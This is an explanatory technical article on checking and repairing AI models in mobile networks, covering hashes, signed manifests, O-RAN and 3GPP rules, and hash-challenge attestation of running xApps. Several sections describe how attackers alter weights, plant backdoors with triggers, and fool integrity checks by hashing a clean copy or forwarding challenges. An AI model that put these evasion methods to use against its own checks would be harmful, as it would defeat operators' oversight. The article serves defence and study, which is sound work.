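# Runtime verification and automatic repair of AI models in mobile networks

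## AI models in mobile networks and how they can be altered

Runtime verification checks that an AI model is still the one the responsible party approved while it is in use. If the check fails, automatic repair begins. The network stops using the suspect model, replaces it with a trusted version and confirms that the replacement works. Mobile operators need both because trained models now make some decisions that fixed algorithms used to make. An attacker who alters one of these models after installation can change how the network behaves while every login and interface still looks normal.

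A mobile network has three parts. User equipment (UE) is the customer's phone, modem or other device. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and the software that controls them. The core network authenticates subscribers, sets up their data sessions and connects them to the internet. 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, began to add AI functions in Release 17 of its 5G specifications (Taksande, Kiran et al., *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*, 2025). All three parts now use AI models.

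### Three models and where their weights lie

A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Copies of them can be in a file in storage, in transit between two machines, in the memory of the running process, and in the separate memory of an accelerator, a chip that does the model's arithmetic. Because these copies are separate, an intact file in storage does not prove that the copy in memory is intact.

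In user equipment, for example, AI models can compress channel measurements. A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone only if it knows how the radio channel distorts the signal. The phone therefore measures the channel and reports the result, known as channel state information (CSI). The report is compressed because a full one would take up too much of the uplink (*Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface*, 2025). In the two-sided design, a neural network in the phone (the encoder) turns the measurement into a short code, and a second network in the base station (the decoder) reconstructs the measurement from it.

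The two halves of the model are usually in different companies' products, and 3GPP has studied three ways to train them. In Type 1, one side trains both halves and hands one over. In Type 2, both sides train together, and in Type 3, each side trains its own half. Most research still uses Type 1 because it is simple, according to *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026). *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) reports that the standards work for Release 19 concentrated on Type 3 and its derivatives. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a working prototype of separate training, in which the device vendor trains an encoder together with a stand-in decoder. It then gives the base-station vendor a data set of channel measurements and the matching codes,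 which the base-station vendor uses to train its own decoder. Neither company has to disclose its weights to the other. This complicates verification, because a change to either half can spoil the result, but there may be no company with a trusted record of the whole model.

The encoder's weights are held in the device's storage and its modem's memory, mostly out of the operator's reach. The device may also receive them over the air. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) describes delivery over the control plane, which carries signalling, the user plane, which carries customer data, or both. The control plane already protects the integrity of its traffic over the radio link, but a large model could crowd out the signalling. Devices repeat their channel reports every few milliseconds to every few hundred milliseconds, so an altered encoder can affect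 the base station's choice of beam almost immediately.

The second example is a traffic-steering application, which decides which cell in the radio access network should serve each device. Such applications belong to O-RAN, an architecture with open interfaces between parts from different vendors, and run on the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, distinguish them by speed. An xApp runs on the near-real-time RIC, with control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and an rApp runs on the non-real-time RIC, with loops above 1 second. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run on the base-station software and act in under 10 milliseconds. A traffic-steering xApp receives measurements from the base stations and sends back control actions over the same interface, called E2.

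A model may come from the operator, the vendor of the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC) or a third party. In *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025) see gaps in how operators procure and admit outside applications and models. Models are usually trained in Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), the O-RAN layer that sets policies and manages the life cycle of applications, because the SMO has a view of the whole network. The weights are then sent to the RIC, where they are stored in an application package, in the memory of a running container (an isolated software package on a shared server) and, if the operator uses accelerators, in accelerator memory.

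In the core, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) trains and runs analytics models. One of its tasks in Release 19 is to predict spikes in signalling load so that other core functions can prepare. The NWDAF has one component for training and one for inference, which means using a trained model on new data. Taksande and colleagues note that an operator can place the two components in different NWDAF instances, and the weights then have to cross the network between them. The core vendor typically supplies the software, but the weights come from training on the operator's own data, so the vendor may never have seen the exact model in service. A wrong forecast has a less direct effect than errors in the other two examples, because nothing happens until another core function acts on it.

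### Tampering and three things that resemble it

Tampering is any change to a deployed model, its code or its configuration that the responsible party did not authorise. If the traffic-steering xApp starts to congest one cell by sending it too many devices, one possible cause is tampering, such as an edit to the model's weights after installation. In that case, the running model would differ from the approved one.

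Poisoned training data could produce the same congestion. An attacker falsifies the measurements before training, and the operator unknowingly approves and installs the resulting model. The running copy matches the approved copy exactly, but both are faulty. Deceptive inputs, which the security literature calls evasion, are false measurements that someone feeds to a sound model while it runs. Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs without an attacker when traffic patterns change from those the model learned, for example after a new stadium opens.

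Comparing a model with its approved version can expose only tampering. Observing the xApp's decisions might reveal trouble in all four cases, but telling drift from an attack takes further statistical work. The cases are also harder to tell apart when a model keeps learning after installation. An attacker who feeds such a model bad data changes its weights through a process the operator authorised, so this counts as poisoning rather than tampering. But a trusted record made at installation will no longer match the model even when nothing is wrong. Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network* says attacks on models are hard to detect because of this continual change.

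These words have other meanings in the industry's threat catalogues. The main catalogue is O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), from the industry group that writes the O-RAN specifications. It lists altering a trained model's parameter file as "Model Parameter Poisoning" and altering its code as "Inference Algorithm Poisoning", although both are tampering in the sense defined above. Its threat type "Tampering" also covers false training data and false inputs. An older version, republished by the European standards institute as ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), is clearer because it has one entry for poisoned training data and another for an altered model. However, its machine-learning clause has only three entries, while the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own 2025 version has more than thirty.

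### Hashes, signatures, checksums and errors

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any length. The common function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one weight or a billion. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore store the approved model's hash as a trusted record, called a reference measurement, and later compare the running copy's hash with it. This comparison won't detect tampering if an attacker can replace both the model and the reference measurement.

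A digital signature links a file to its approver. The approver holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The approver computes the signature from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The signature is not evidence that the model is good, because a vendor can sign a poisoned model without knowing it is poisoned.

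Checksums are simpler than hashes and take less computation, but they are meant to catch accidental changes. The most basic kind adds up the stored numbers. Weights of 12, -7 and 30 sum to 35, so if a fault changes the 12 to 13, the sum becomes 36, which reveals the error. An attacker could change the weights to 13, -8 and 30, which also sum to 35, and the checksum would miss it. Stronger checksums make such compensating changes harder, but without a secret value they do not offer the protection of a hash.

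A machine that runs any of these three calculations can report a false result, so a check has to assume that some component works correctly. This component, often a piece of hardware, is called the root of trust. It makes attestation possible. In attestation, one system, the attester, supplies evidence of its software state, and another, the verifier, evaluates that evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it loaded.

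Checks also make errors, either flagging an intact model (a false alarm) or passing an altered one (a missed detection). For checks that measure behaviour, a stricter threshold catches more altered models but also flags more intact ones. Even small error rates matter at network scale. If an operator checks 1,000 models once a minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, staff will face 1,440 false alarms a day. A hash comparison makes almost no statistical errors of this kind, but it can fail in other ways, for example when somebody installs a legitimate update and forgets to change the reference hash.

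### Five attacker positions

The attacker positions below are listed from weak to strong, based mainly on which defences each one gets past. The order is rough because, for instance, a memory fault gets past software permissions that stop an ordinary write, but may give the attacker less control over the result.

The weakest attacker can replace a stored file. ETSI's edition of the catalogue describes two ways this can happen. An intruder in the SMO can change an update package before the network accepts it. An intruder in the O-Cloud, the cloud platform that hosts O-RAN software, can change the image as the application starts. A hash or signature check detects the replacement if the check happens after the change and before the model runs.

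An attacker with valid credentials does not need to break in at that point. The same edition lists stolen accounts as a way past access controls, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's version adds poorly secured maintenance interfaces. A stolen operator account may permit an upload, but it does not give the attacker the vendor's signing key. O-RAN rules require the vendor to sign applications and the SMO to validate the signature. If the attacker can also sign, the harmful model becomes the approved one, and comparing it with a reference will not reveal the change. Reinstalling an old version with known weaknesses can have a similar effect, because the vendor's signature on it may still be valid.

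An attacker can alter a model in process memory without changing the stored file, so a check of the file on disk will still pass. The attacker needs code on the same machine with enough rights to reach the model's memory, or a flaw that gives such access. ETSI's edition lists malicious memory access among the threats to the layer that connects O-RAN software to hardware accelerators, and rates the tampering variant as high in severity and medium in likelihood.

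Memory faults can alter a model without write permission. Physically disturbing a memory chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. These bit flips also happen by accident, and laboratory experiments have caused them deliberately. One flip can be enough to matter. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38. The operating system has no ordinary write to block or log, because no program writes to the model.

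The strongest attacker controls the host, meaning the operating system or the layer that runs the containers. This attacker can read and change every application on the machine and interfere with the checks, for example by giving the checking program a clean copy of the weights while the altered copy stays in use. ETSI's edition rates this threat as high in both severity and likelihood. It also warns that an untrusted host's interference with a trusted container would be undetectable unless attestation covers the hardware and software beneath the container.

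The table shows what each kind of check can detect in principle. In practice, detection also depends on when the check runs and what it covers. For example, a check of process memory does not cover a separate copy in the accelerator.

| Attacker position | Signature check at installation | Hash of the stored file | Repeated check of weights in memory | Hardware attestation | Tests or monitoring of behaviour |
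|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a stored file | Yes, if the change came first | Yes | Yes, once the altered file loads | Yes, if it covers the model | Only if observed outputs change |
| Issues an update with valid credentials | Only if the attacker cannot sign | No, if the reference changes too | No, if the reference changes too | No, if the reference changes too | Only if observed outputs change |
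| Writes to process memory | No | No | Yes | Only if it measures again after loading | Only if observed outputs change |
| Causes memory faults | No | No | Yes | Only if it measures again after loading | Only if observed outputs change |
| Controls the host | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Yes, if it covers the host software | Only if observed outputs change and the observer is outside the host |

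The condition in the last column is serious. An attacker may install a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Until the trigger occurs, the altered model can behave just like the approved one.

### Laboratory evidence and real intrusions

The evidence that attackers can alter or mislead network models comes from laboratories and threat studies. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025), for example, reviews attacks on machine learning in O-RAN and demonstrates one on a traffic-steering model. The risk ratings in the catalogues are expert judgements about severity and likelihood, not counts of incidents.

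However, attackers have broken into operators' networks. Ericsson cites the Salt Typhoon campaign, in which state-backed attackers established themselves in several operators' networks at the same time. Such access could put an attacker in some of the positions above, though it is not evidence that anyone used it to change a model. Ericsson's paper describes security for AI in mobile networks as in an "early, formative phase", in contrast to the mature protection of open interfaces.

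The defences have changed since the ratings quoted above. ETSI's edition recorded no existing requirements to protect against control of the host. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) reports that its security group strengthened the O-Cloud rules on software integrity and container isolation during 2025, and that model integrity is now one of its mandatory AI requirements. Its specifications for protecting the accelerator layer are still unfinished.

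## Signed models and what the standards check before a model runs

Every comparison between a running model and the approved one relies on the reference measurement, so a mistake in that record affects all later checks. For example, if the approver leaves out a file, the comparisons will not detect changes to that file.

### From model files to a signed manifest

A deployed model usually consists of several files. The traffic-steering xApp might have one for the weights, one for how the layers connect, one for the constants that scale incoming measurements, and one for settings. Suppose the settings require a neighbouring cell's signal to be 3 decibels stronger before a device moves to it. Changing the 3 to 30 would keep almost every device in its present cell, but the weights would still match the approved ones.

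The approver therefore records all the files together in a manifest, a list of everything that belongs to the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. The approver hashes every file.
2. The approver lists each file's name and hash in the manifest, together with the model's version and configuration.
3. The approver signs the manifest.
4. At installation, the receiving system checks the signature with a public key it already holds, hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest.
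5. At loading, the machine that will run the model repeats the comparison before it opens the files.

Signing the whole manifest is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from version 4 with the settings from version 5, and every signature would still be valid. The version number lets the receiving system refuse an older release, provided the system keeps a trusted record of the newest one it has accepted. The system should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because the program might load it.

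The check at loading has to happen before the program opens the files because some model formats can contain code that runs when a file is opened. The check also detects changes made to the stored files since installation.

Before a model runs on an accelerator, software often converts its weights, for instance from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. The converted file does nearly the same job but has a different hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. The approver has to sign each converted version or trust the machine that converts them.

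Manifests could also help with the two-sided channel-state model, whose encoder and decoder come from different companies. The device vendor could supply a hash of the encoder, and the base-station vendor a hash of the decoder. Their joint manifest would record which pair they tested together, without either company having to disclose its weights.

General specifications for signing models are recent. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published one that follows the manifest design. The signer produces a separate signature file that covers the hashes of all the model's files. To sign, they can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or a short-lived certificate tied to an online identity. The specification is not specific to telecoms, and an operator would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

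ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) covers the data centres and cloud platforms where models are trained and run. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the standard's services include integrity verification for AI assets and support for a Model Bill of Materials, an inventory for models. An inventory can help an operator find which deployed models share a faulty component, but detecting an altered file still requires a hash comparison.

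### Checking one block with a hash tree

If a large file has only a single hash, the verifier must read the entire file to check any part of it. A hash tree avoids this. The approver divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains. The approver signs the root.

The tree below has four blocks. To keep the numbers short, it replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule that multiplies the left value by 3 and the right value by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. This rule isn't secure, but the steps are the same.

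```
                 19  (signed root)
               /    \
             51      38
            /  \    /  \
          12   45  83   27
Block:     1    2   3    4
```

The hashes of blocks 1 and 2 are 12 and 45. Their parent is 51, the last two digits of 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351. In the same way, 83 and 27 give 438, which becomes 38, and the two parents, 51 and 38, give 419, which becomes 19.

Suppose the verifier checks only block 3. It reads the block and computes its hash, 83. It also needs two values from the tree, 27 for block 4 and 51 for the left half. It combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, which matches the signed root. If someone had altered block 3 so that its hash was 84, the verifier would have obtained 41 and then 40, which does not match the signed root. The values 27 and 51 can come from an untrusted machine because, with a secure hash, nobody can find false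 values that lead to the right root.

The savings grow with the size of the model. A 1-gibibyte model (about a billion bytes) divided into 4-kibibyte blocks has 262,144 blocks. To check one block, the verifier needs 18 additional hashes, totaling 576 bytes. A plain signed list of all the block hashes would also work, but it would take up 8 mebibytes. With 1-mebibyte blocks, the list would shrink to 32 kibibytes, so a tree is most useful when the blocks are small or the verifier has little trusted memory.

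Even with a hash tree, a verifier that checks only some blocks can miss an alteration. If an attacker has altered one of the 262,144 blocks and the verifier checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding the alteration is about 0.4 per cent. Trees work better when the system checks each block as it reads it from storage. Android phones do this for their system software with a Linux component called dm-verity.

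### What O-RAN requires for application packages

O-RAN has adopted rules for signing applications. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's text, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

The vendor must test the application and sign it before delivery. It can sign either the complete package or a manifest that lists the hash of each file. On receipt, the SMO checks the signature using a root certificate, the top-level record that establishes which signing keys to trust. This certificate must reach the operator separately, over a trusted channel. Otherwise an attacker could send a false package with a false certificate that appears to confirm it.

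The operator then adds its own signature, which ties the package to that operator, and places the package in a catalogue. When the O-Cloud starts the application, it must verify both signatures and check the package for unauthorised changes. An attacker who has stolen only the vendor's key would therefore still have to get the operator to sign.

These rules cover the first attacker position, replacement of a stored file, fairly well, but they are weaker against rollback to old versions. Under ETSI's edition, the O-Cloud *shall* prevent unauthorised rollback of its own platform software, but applications only *should* have protection against a downgrade to a vulnerable version. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), version 15 of the security requirements has since strengthened the rules against unauthorised installation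 and on handling failed updates and rollbacks, and these rules extend to application software.

It is also unclear whether a package signature always covers the model. ETSI's edition lists the minimum contents of a package as the software image, the signing certificate and the signatures, but does not mention weights. If the vendor puts the weights inside the image, the signature covers them. But O-RAN is developing ways to handle models separately. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's July 2026 announcement includes a new use case for storing models over R1, the interface between rApps and the non-real-time RIC, and changes to the programming interfaces for training and deploying models. A model delivered separately needs its own signature, or the operator has to apply the package rules to it.

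An application's certificate doesn't fill this gap. When an xApp registers with the near-real-time RIC, it generates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key. The platform assigns it an identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing it. The xApp uses this certificate to log in to the platform's services. Altering the model's weights doesn't change the key or the certificate, so a tampered xApp can still log in.

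The mandatory requirement for model integrity is newer. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's February 2026 summary of version 14 lists it under AI security but does not specify when an operator must check integrity. Checking at installation and checking every minute could both fit that description, but they would stop different attackers.

### What 3GPP requires for core and base-station models

In the core, the Analytical Data Repository Function (ADRF) can store the NWDAF's models, and other functions retrieve them from it. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) examined this arrangement for Release 18. The study does not treat the repository as fully trustworthy. It also notes that the existing scheme authorises access to a whole service or operation, so the repository can't check whether a particular function may retrieve a particular model.

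The threats the study lists under model storage and sharing are about theft: an unauthorised function might retrieve a model, or a compromised repository might expose one. The study proposes protecting models between producer and consumer and having the producer authorise each consumer. Eight of its nine candidate solutions on this topic have "authorization" or "authorized" in their titles. Protection between producer and consumer could include a signature that reveals changes, but the threat list does not cover a repository that distributes an altered model.

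3GPP sets binding requirements in specifications, not studies. The main one here is TS 33.501, which sets out the security architecture of 5G. 3GPP (2025) lists a Release 18 work item on the same subject, and work items, unlike studies, lead to changes in specifications. TS 33.501 already provides for encrypted connections between core functions. These connections reveal changes made in transit, but not changes made to a model inside the repository. Detecting those would require a signature or hash from the model's producer.

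The rules on software are firmer for base stations. According to the summary of TS 33.501 in ETSI's edition of the O-RAN requirements, a base station must use authorised software and data, ensure that attempts to change them are authorised, and verify software updates before installing them. A channel-state decoder delivered in a software update would come under these rules. The requirement to use authorised software has no time limit, but the only check mentioned in the summary takes place before installation.

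3GPP has not yet settled this for 6G. The February 2026 draft of its *Study on Security for the 6G System*, part of Release 20, divides the work into seven areas, none of which is about AI. Two of them could still be useful for models. The security architecture area includes trust anchors, the components or certificates that other checks rely on, though the draft has no details on them. The monitoring area covers collecting security data from the core, from management systems and from the signals that devices send to the network. In *Designing 6G security*, Ericsson expects 3GPP's security group to write standards for the security of AI systems, but this is a company's forecast, so operators can't design to it yet.

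### Which documents cover a model in operation

Signature checks end when the application starts, and a container can then run for months. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026) compares what eight O-RAN security documents provide for this period. The team includes Nokia researchers and proposes a new O-RAN use case to fill the gap it describes, so it has an interest in finding one, but the comparison is specific enough to check. The table summarises the comparison.

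| O-RAN document | Type | What it provides for rApps and xApps |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements and controls | Specification | Registration, identities and access rights; no required integrity check in operation |
| Security tests | Specification | Tests of package signatures, access rights and decommissioning; none of integrity in operation |
| Application lifecycle security | Study | Suggests a hash check in operation as a potential requirement, but doubts its feasibility |
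| Threat modelling | Study | Treats compromised applications as a major risk; no defences in operation |
| Zero-trust architecture | Study | Identifies gaps and extra controls; no attestation in operation |
| SMO security | Study | Analyses compromised rApps; no integrity check in operation |
| Near-real-time RIC and xApps | Study | Recommends safeguards before deployment; no check afterwards |
| O-Cloud security | Study | Recommends measuring containers at launch and in use; no procedure specific to rApps or xApps |

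Two of the eight documents, the studies on application lifecycle security and the O-Cloud, discuss checking software integrity during operation, but neither is binding. The two specifications contain binding text, but none of it requires anyone to check a running rApp or xApp, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, who suggest sending hash challenges to running applications.

ETSI's edition of the security requirements largely supports their reading, with two exceptions that the comparison omits. The O-Cloud must continuously monitor the files of its drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as accelerators. It regularly hashes these files, compares the hashes with stored baseline values and logs any mismatch. The SMO must also establish a baseline configuration for each application, and the O-Cloud must log unauthorised departures from it.

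So O-RAN already requires repeated checks during operation, but not of the model. The configuration check might catch the change from 3 decibels to 30 in the earlier example if the operator includes that setting in the baseline. The driver rule shows that the O-RAN ALLIANCE considers repeated hashing practical for files in storage. Extending the rule to model files would be a modest change to the text and would catch files replaced after startup, but not changes to process memory.

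The new heading on model integrity in version 14 might go further, but Alimohammadi and colleagues found nothing in the security requirements that calls for a check during operation. This suggests that the heading does not require one, unless they used an earlier version. The zero-trust study has also advanced, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE reports that its specifications have reached "Initial", the second of four levels in the US cybersecurity agency's maturity model. A network can evidently reach that level without checking the integrity of running applications.

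3GPP's 2023 study warns that a core function may misbehave because of corrupted internal data or faulty configuration, and that its earlier authentication is then no longer a reason to trust it. The study proposes that the NWDAF look for unusual behaviour, such as failed access attempts or heavy use of resources. It leaves the detection method to vendors and does not propose comparing the function's software or models with an approved copy.

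### References for models that keep learning

All these rules assume that an approved model does not change until the next release. A model that keeps learning soon stops matching its reference hash. Hashes do not show how similar two models are, so comparing them cannot distinguish an hour of normal training from sabotage.

The problem is manageable if the operator retrains centrally. When the SMO produces a new traffic-steering model every week, the operator can test each one, sign a new manifest and replace the reference. Alimohammadi and colleagues recommend this approach, in which a reference matches an approved version and changes only through authorised lifecycle steps. The new model and its reference must take effect together.

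Federated learning is harder to secure. Several NWDAFs each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes, rather than the data, to a server that combines them. 3GPP's study warns that an unauthorised participant could damage the shared model. It proposes that the server must be authorised to include each participant, and each participant must be authorised to join. These rules exclude unauthorised participants but do not stop an authorised NWDAF from sending changes learned from poisoned data.

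Local adaptation creates the most references. If each of 1,000 cells adjusts its own copy of the model every day, the operator has 1,000 new models a day that the vendor has never seen. There are three main ways to keep a useful reference when this happens.

The operator can sign every update with little computation, because a signature covers only a hash, but approving each update takes more effort. A person could not realistically review 1,000 updates a day. If the training system signs automatically, the signature proves only that the update came from that system. The operator could use it to detect later changes to the weights, but the system would also sign a model trained on false measurements. An automatic test before signing reduces this risk, and the signing key should be on a different machine from the training software. In federated learning, it is best to run this test after the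 server combines the participants' changes, because one signed model can then serve all of them.

Another option is to freeze part of the model. Suppose a traffic-steering model has a million weights and only the 10,000 in its final layer may change. The other 990,000 keep a fixed hash, so any change to them is immediately visible. But the final layer chooses the cell, so an attacker who can write to it could raise one cell's score until the model always chooses that cell, and the hash of the frozen part would still match. Freezing also reduces accuracy when conditions change more than the final layer can adapt to.

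Finally, the operator can limit how far the weights may move from an approved version. The verifier then needs the approved weights themselves, not just their hash, which takes more storage and may require access that a vendor doesn't want to give. The choice of limit is also difficult. A common measure of distance squares the change in each weight, adds the squares and takes the square root:

d = √(Σ(wᵢ − rᵢ)²)

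Here wᵢ is a current weight and rᵢ is the corresponding approved one. The distance is 1 if a million weights each move by 0.001, and also if a single weight moves by 1 while the others stay the same. A limit of 1 would therefore allow both normal training spread over the whole model and a large edit to one weight.

A second limit of, say, 0.01 per weight would block the large edit, but small changes can still add up. If an artificial neuron adds 1,000 inputs that are each close to 1, raising all its weights by 0.001 increases the total by about 1, which may be enough to change a decision. An attacker can also move the model a little every day until it is far from anything a person approved, if the verifier compares each update only with the previous one. Comparing with a fixed version prevents this, but legitimate learning will eventually reach the limit and require a new approval.

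Signing each tested release is the most reliable of these options for models that the operator retrains centrally or through a federated server, because it preserves an exact reference. For models that adapt locally, it seems more practical to combine an exact hash of a frozen part with limits on the rest and a new signed reference at regular intervals. However, tampering within those limits looks the same as learning, so the operator has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

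### Harmful models with valid signatures

Even an exact reference shows only that the model is the one somebody approved. Under the O-RAN rules, the vendor's tests can include vulnerability scans, analysis of the software and simulated break-ins, and the operator must test the package for known vulnerabilities. These tests are for finding weaknesses in code, but a model can have a backdoor in its weights even when the program that runs it works as intended.

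Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one exact combination of four measurements, each of which can take 100 values. There are 100 million combinations, so a test with a million different ones, picked at random, has a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger. If the vendor and the operator sign such a model, reinstalling the package will restore the backdoor, so a repair has to start from a different version.

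## Hash challenges to running network applications

Because signature checks end when an application starts, researchers have tested hash challenges on running xApps. The near-real-time RIC repeatedly requests a hash of an xApp's code from the xApp itself and compares the response with a trusted copy.

### One challenge cycle

Before deployment, the operator gives the RIC a trusted image of the xApp's code. The xApp's developer adds a small program, the attestation agent, that responds to challenges. Each cycle has five steps:

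1. The RIC generates a random number, the seed, and sends it to the xApp.
2. The agent hashes the xApp's executable memory together with the seed.
3. The agent returns the hash to the RIC.
4. The RIC hashes its trusted image with the same seed.
5. The RIC compares the two hashes and reports the result to the SMO.

The seed prevents the reuse of old answers. Without it, the correct hash would be the same every time, so an altered xApp could store it once and keep returning it. A 256-bit seed has so many possible values that nobody can prepare all the answers in advance.

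Putting the seed before the code in the calculation is safest because SHA-256 processes data in order, 64 bytes at a time. If the seed came last, an altered xApp could store the intermediate result for the clean code and redo only the final step.

Seeds also make more work for the RIC. The correct answer changes with every seed, so the RIC can't use the fixed hash in the signed manifest. It needs the whole trusted image and has to repeat the whole calculation.

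### Two prototypes on FlexRIC

In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues added hash challenges to FlexRIC, an open-source near-real-time RIC. They also added a filter for malicious messages and a detector for false measurements. They tested the challenges on an xApp that collects performance measurements from base stations and takes up about 8.5 MB of memory. They also made a 16 MB version by adding code that left its main function unchanged. The RIC challenged the xApps every five seconds, using SHA-256.

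The first round took about 22 ms for the smaller xApp and 38 ms for the larger one, because the RIC had to read the trusted image from disk. Later rounds took about 0.67 ms per MB, or roughly 6 ms and 11 ms. These times run from the RIC's request to the end of its comparison, so they include both hash calculations. The team also tested detection by injecting code into the running xApp's memory, and the check detected it in every experiment.

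The 2026 prototype comes from Alimohammadi and colleagues' paper proposing attestation as an O-RAN use case. They changed how the RIC reads the trusted image, which cut the verification overhead by about 30 per cent. They then compared four hash functions on an xApp of about 10 MB, with 50 rounds each. All four took less than 40 ms per cycle. SHA-512 took about twice as long as SHA-256, and SHA3-256 was the slowest. The team considers SHA-256 the most suitable for frequent checks.

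### Where an xApp keeps its weights

Linux divides a running program's memory into regions with different permissions. The Linux manual page *proc_pid_maps(5)* uses r for read, w for write, x for execute and p for private. In its example, the program's code is in a region marked r-xp. The heap, which is memory that a program requests while it runs, is marked rw-p.

The 2026 prototype hashes only the executable (r-xp) memory regions. Alimohammadi and colleagues excluded writable memory because its contents can change during normal operation, which leaves no stable reference to compare against. In their tests, the check detected changes to existing code and new code in an added executable region, but not changes outside the executable regions.

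This limitation is serious for AI models. When a traffic-steering xApp starts, a software library typically reads the weights from a file and copies them to the heap. If an attacker then alters the weights, the code is unchanged, so the agent still returns the correct hash. The same applies to settings in writable memory, such as the 3-decibel threshold in the earlier example.

If an xApp is written in Python, even its program logic is usually in writable memory. The executable regions contain the interpreter and compiled libraries, which stay the same when someone alters the xApp's code. The 2025 team's detector for false measurements is written partly in Python, so a hash of executable memory would leave part of it unchecked.

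Some developers build the weights into the program. Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN*, exported two small models as C code and compiled them into a FlexRIC xApp. The hash may still miss the weights, because compilers often put constants in a region that is readable but not executable (r--p). Adding such regions to the hash would be fairly easy, since their contents seldom change after startup.

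In other designs, the model runs outside the xApp. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) calls this file-based deployment, in which a separate inference environment runs the model and sends the results to one or more applications. The O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), which develops open-source O-RAN software, has an xApp of this kind for predicting users' quality of experience. According to O-RAN SC's *QoE Prediction assist xApp Overview*, the developers removed the inference function, and the xApp now sends its requests to a separate service. O-RAN SC's *user guide* lists the settings for the service's address. Hashing this xApp can't reveal altered weights, and an attacker who changes the address could connect it to a different model.

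### Including the weights in the hash

To include weights on the heap in the hash, the xApp has to record their location when it loads them and keep them apart from the buffers for intermediate results. It can then mark the weights as read-only, because ordinary inference does not change them. This gives the agent a stable region to hash and blocks ordinary writes, although an attacker with enough privileges can remove the protection.

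The RIC needs a trusted copy that matches byte for byte. If the library rearranges or converts the weights during loading, the operator must load the approved model the same way to produce that copy. Models that keep learning need a new copy after every approved update.

The extra computing time can be very small. The detector that Alimohammadi and colleagues built in 2025 has 131,076 parameters. At four bytes each, they occupy about 0.52 MB, so they would add 0.35 ms to a check at the measured rate. For models of this size, most of the work would be changing the loading software.

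Weights in an accelerator's memory are harder to check. If the main processor hashes them before they go to the accelerator, an attacker can alter them between the check and their use. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose calculating the hash on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. They expect this to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. But they state that tamper-proof verification will require future Intel hardware. Until then, an attacker who controls the machine could falsify the result.

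### Correct answers from an altered xApp

An altered xApp can still pass a hash challenge if the attacker controls its agent, which can hash a clean copy of the code while the xApp runs something else. A fresh seed doesn't prevent this, because the agent can combine any seed with the clean copy. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2025 and stated that their design assumes an uncompromised agent. Their perfect detection rate is therefore little evidence that the design would catch attackers who also alter the agent.

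This weakness is common to software-based attestation. *Attestation Waves* (2021) describes how a compromised device can calculate the right answer from a duplicate in another part of memory, or use a proxy attack, in which it forwards the challenge to another device that can calculate the answer.

Some earlier designs detect such tricks by timing the response, which arrives late if the attacker's detour requires extra instructions. However, hashing a copy with SHA-256 takes about as long as hashing the original, so the calculation has to depend on where the code and data are. *SAGE* (2022), a design for GPUs, explains that the checksum must include the addresses of both the current instruction and the data it reads.

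Normal variation in response times is another difficulty. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) reports the argument that tight time limits hardly work for remote attestation, because network delays are unpredictable and computing times are hard to estimate. In the 2025 prototype, reading the trusted image from disk alone raised the total time from about 6 ms to 22 ms, and an attacker's detour could add much less than that.

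*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) found no software-based attestation protocol that had been formally proven secure without assuming an isolated device. That assumption does not suit an xApp, which has to exchange messages with the network to work. The RIC could block the xApp's other connections during a check, but that would interrupt the xApp's control decisions.

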